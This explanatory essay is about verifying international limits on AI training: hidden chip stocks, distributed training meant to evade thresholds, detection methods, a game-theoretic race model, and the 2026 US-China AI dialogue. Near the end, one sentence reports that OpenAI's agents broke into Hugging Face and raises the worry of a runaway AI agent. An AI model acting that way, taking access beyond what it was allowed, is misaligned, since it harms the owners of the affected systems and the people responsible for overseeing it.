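In arms control, breakout is when a state abandons a limit and races to build the weapon before others can react. An agreement to limit AI training has the same problem. Each side needs to know how many chips the other could hide and what it could do with them before anyone noticed.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to hide a site, outsiders can't rule out that it has the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Proposed agreements would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak speed, so a single hidden site with 10,000 of them would reach the lowest limit in about 28 hours and the highest in about three years. A site with 100,000 would take about three hours and four months. Real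 runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

| Hidden chips (H100e) | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 300,000 | 1 hour | 4 days | 6 weeks |

A hidden site could therefore break most of the proposed limits within weeks or months. But breaking a limit is much easier than gaining an advantage that matters. If a country's largest open project had 200,000 H100e, adding a secret 100,000 would gain it just under two months under the lag formula.

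The most detailed modelling of covert projects comes from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* imagines an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, reports the estimate that the two sides could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. By the scenario's estimates, a party that hid the other 1.5 percent and trained the most dangerous AI it could would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

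A hidden project with 1.5 percent of the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025 would have 300,000, or three-quarters of what OpenAI had a year earlier. It would need methods 67 times as efficient to match a project using the world's whole stock. At the usual threefold gain in efficiency each year, that would take just under four years. An estimate of more than a decade must assume a more distant goal, much slower research in secret, or both. Slower research is plausible, because a small hidden team could run fewer experiments and would have fewer colleagues to learn from. But nobody has observed such a project, and the margin of safety depends on the assumption that its research would be slower.

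A cheater could also avoid large sites by spreading training over many small clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this with clusters no larger than 16 H100e, joined by ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates. In the simulation, a developer with up to two years to finish could pass 10²⁴ operations with $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion.

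The $3.8 billion run would produce a weaker model than the run's size suggests. It would need 4,706 clusters, about 75,000 H100s in all, and each pair of clusters would have to hold a complete copy of the model in memory. That limits the model to about 180 billion parameters, far too few for so much training. Rahman calculates that the result would match a normal run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about what OpenAI used for GPT-4. On these figures, a country could use scattered clusters to get around a strict limit but would remain well short of today's frontier.

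Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a strict agreement and so has an interest in showing that evasion can be prevented. Rahman's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that whistleblowers, chip tracking, forensic accounting and a registration limit based on memory as well as speed would together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also expects whistleblower programmes and records of each chip's successive owners to work even against small clusters, which satellites and inspections would struggle to find.

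The strictest proposal would register sites with as few as 16 H100e, but satellites can reliably see only those with 10,000 or more. An agreement would therefore depend on records and human sources to find sites between those sizes. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include no method for finding hidden sites. Another, from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes satellites, aircraft, power records, whistleblowers and interviews.

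As methods improve, a hidden run also needs fewer chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run that needs 100,000 H100e today will need 10,000 in about two years, close to the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. At the 16-fold annual rate that the institute estimated for catching up with known capabilities, the same drop would take ten months. Astral Codex Ten accepts that both sides can no longer enforce an agreement once academic hardware is enough, and says that stopping the trend entirely might need measures that look authoritarian.

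Governments can start monitoring a rival's AI compute without an agreement. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to do this without the rival's cooperation.

### When knowing the rival's position adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models teams racing to build the first powerful AI and finds that better information can intensify their rivalry.

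Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for a lack of skill by cutting safety. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster and everybody gets 0. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike a rival's victory.

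If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses

$$s = \frac{\mu}{n e}$$

or 1 if that is smaller. If everyone knows every team's skill, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. Suppose the leader chooses *s*. The runner-up could still win by dropping its own safety level just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is secure as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, so it chooses

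$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

again with a maximum of 1.

If μ and *e* both equal 1 for two teams with no information, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With full information, the average gap in skill between the teams is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. It is also 67 percent if each team knows only its own skill.

The average hides a large difference between close races and lopsided ones. The risk falls to 20 percent if the teams learn that the gap is 0.8, but rises to 90 percent if they learn that it is 0.1. In this example, learning the gap raises the risk whenever the gap is less than 0.5, which happens three times in four.

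In this model, discovering a large hidden stock of Chinese chips would be dangerous because the American laboratories would learn that their lead was small. They could slow down if they had proof that their lead was long, or if an exaggerated fear, such as the missile gap, were corrected. But proof of a long American lead might frighten Beijing, so disclosing strong internal American models could make the laboratories more careful and also make sabotage more likely.

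The model omits a great deal by assuming that teams choose their safety level once, have exact information, and can't sabotage each other or sign an agreement. The lack of agreements matters most, because once two sides have agreed to a limit, information can let each keep to it without fearing that the other is secretly ahead. The UN paper refers to this benefit when it argues that shared, verified information would reduce geopolitical tension. Without an agreement, knowing that a race is close may only speed it up.

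### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China took a first step towards exchanging information by announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

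Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said about the talks before Trump travelled to China in November. They were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct way to warn of serious incidents. Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. It was still the most concrete result either side had reported by the start of December.

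None of these aims would require either government to declare its chips or its unreleased models. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack, a realistic worry since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would help less in a panic over hidden capacity, because a state would deny having a secret reserve whether or not it had one. Inspections could check that denial, but Trump said at the November summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.
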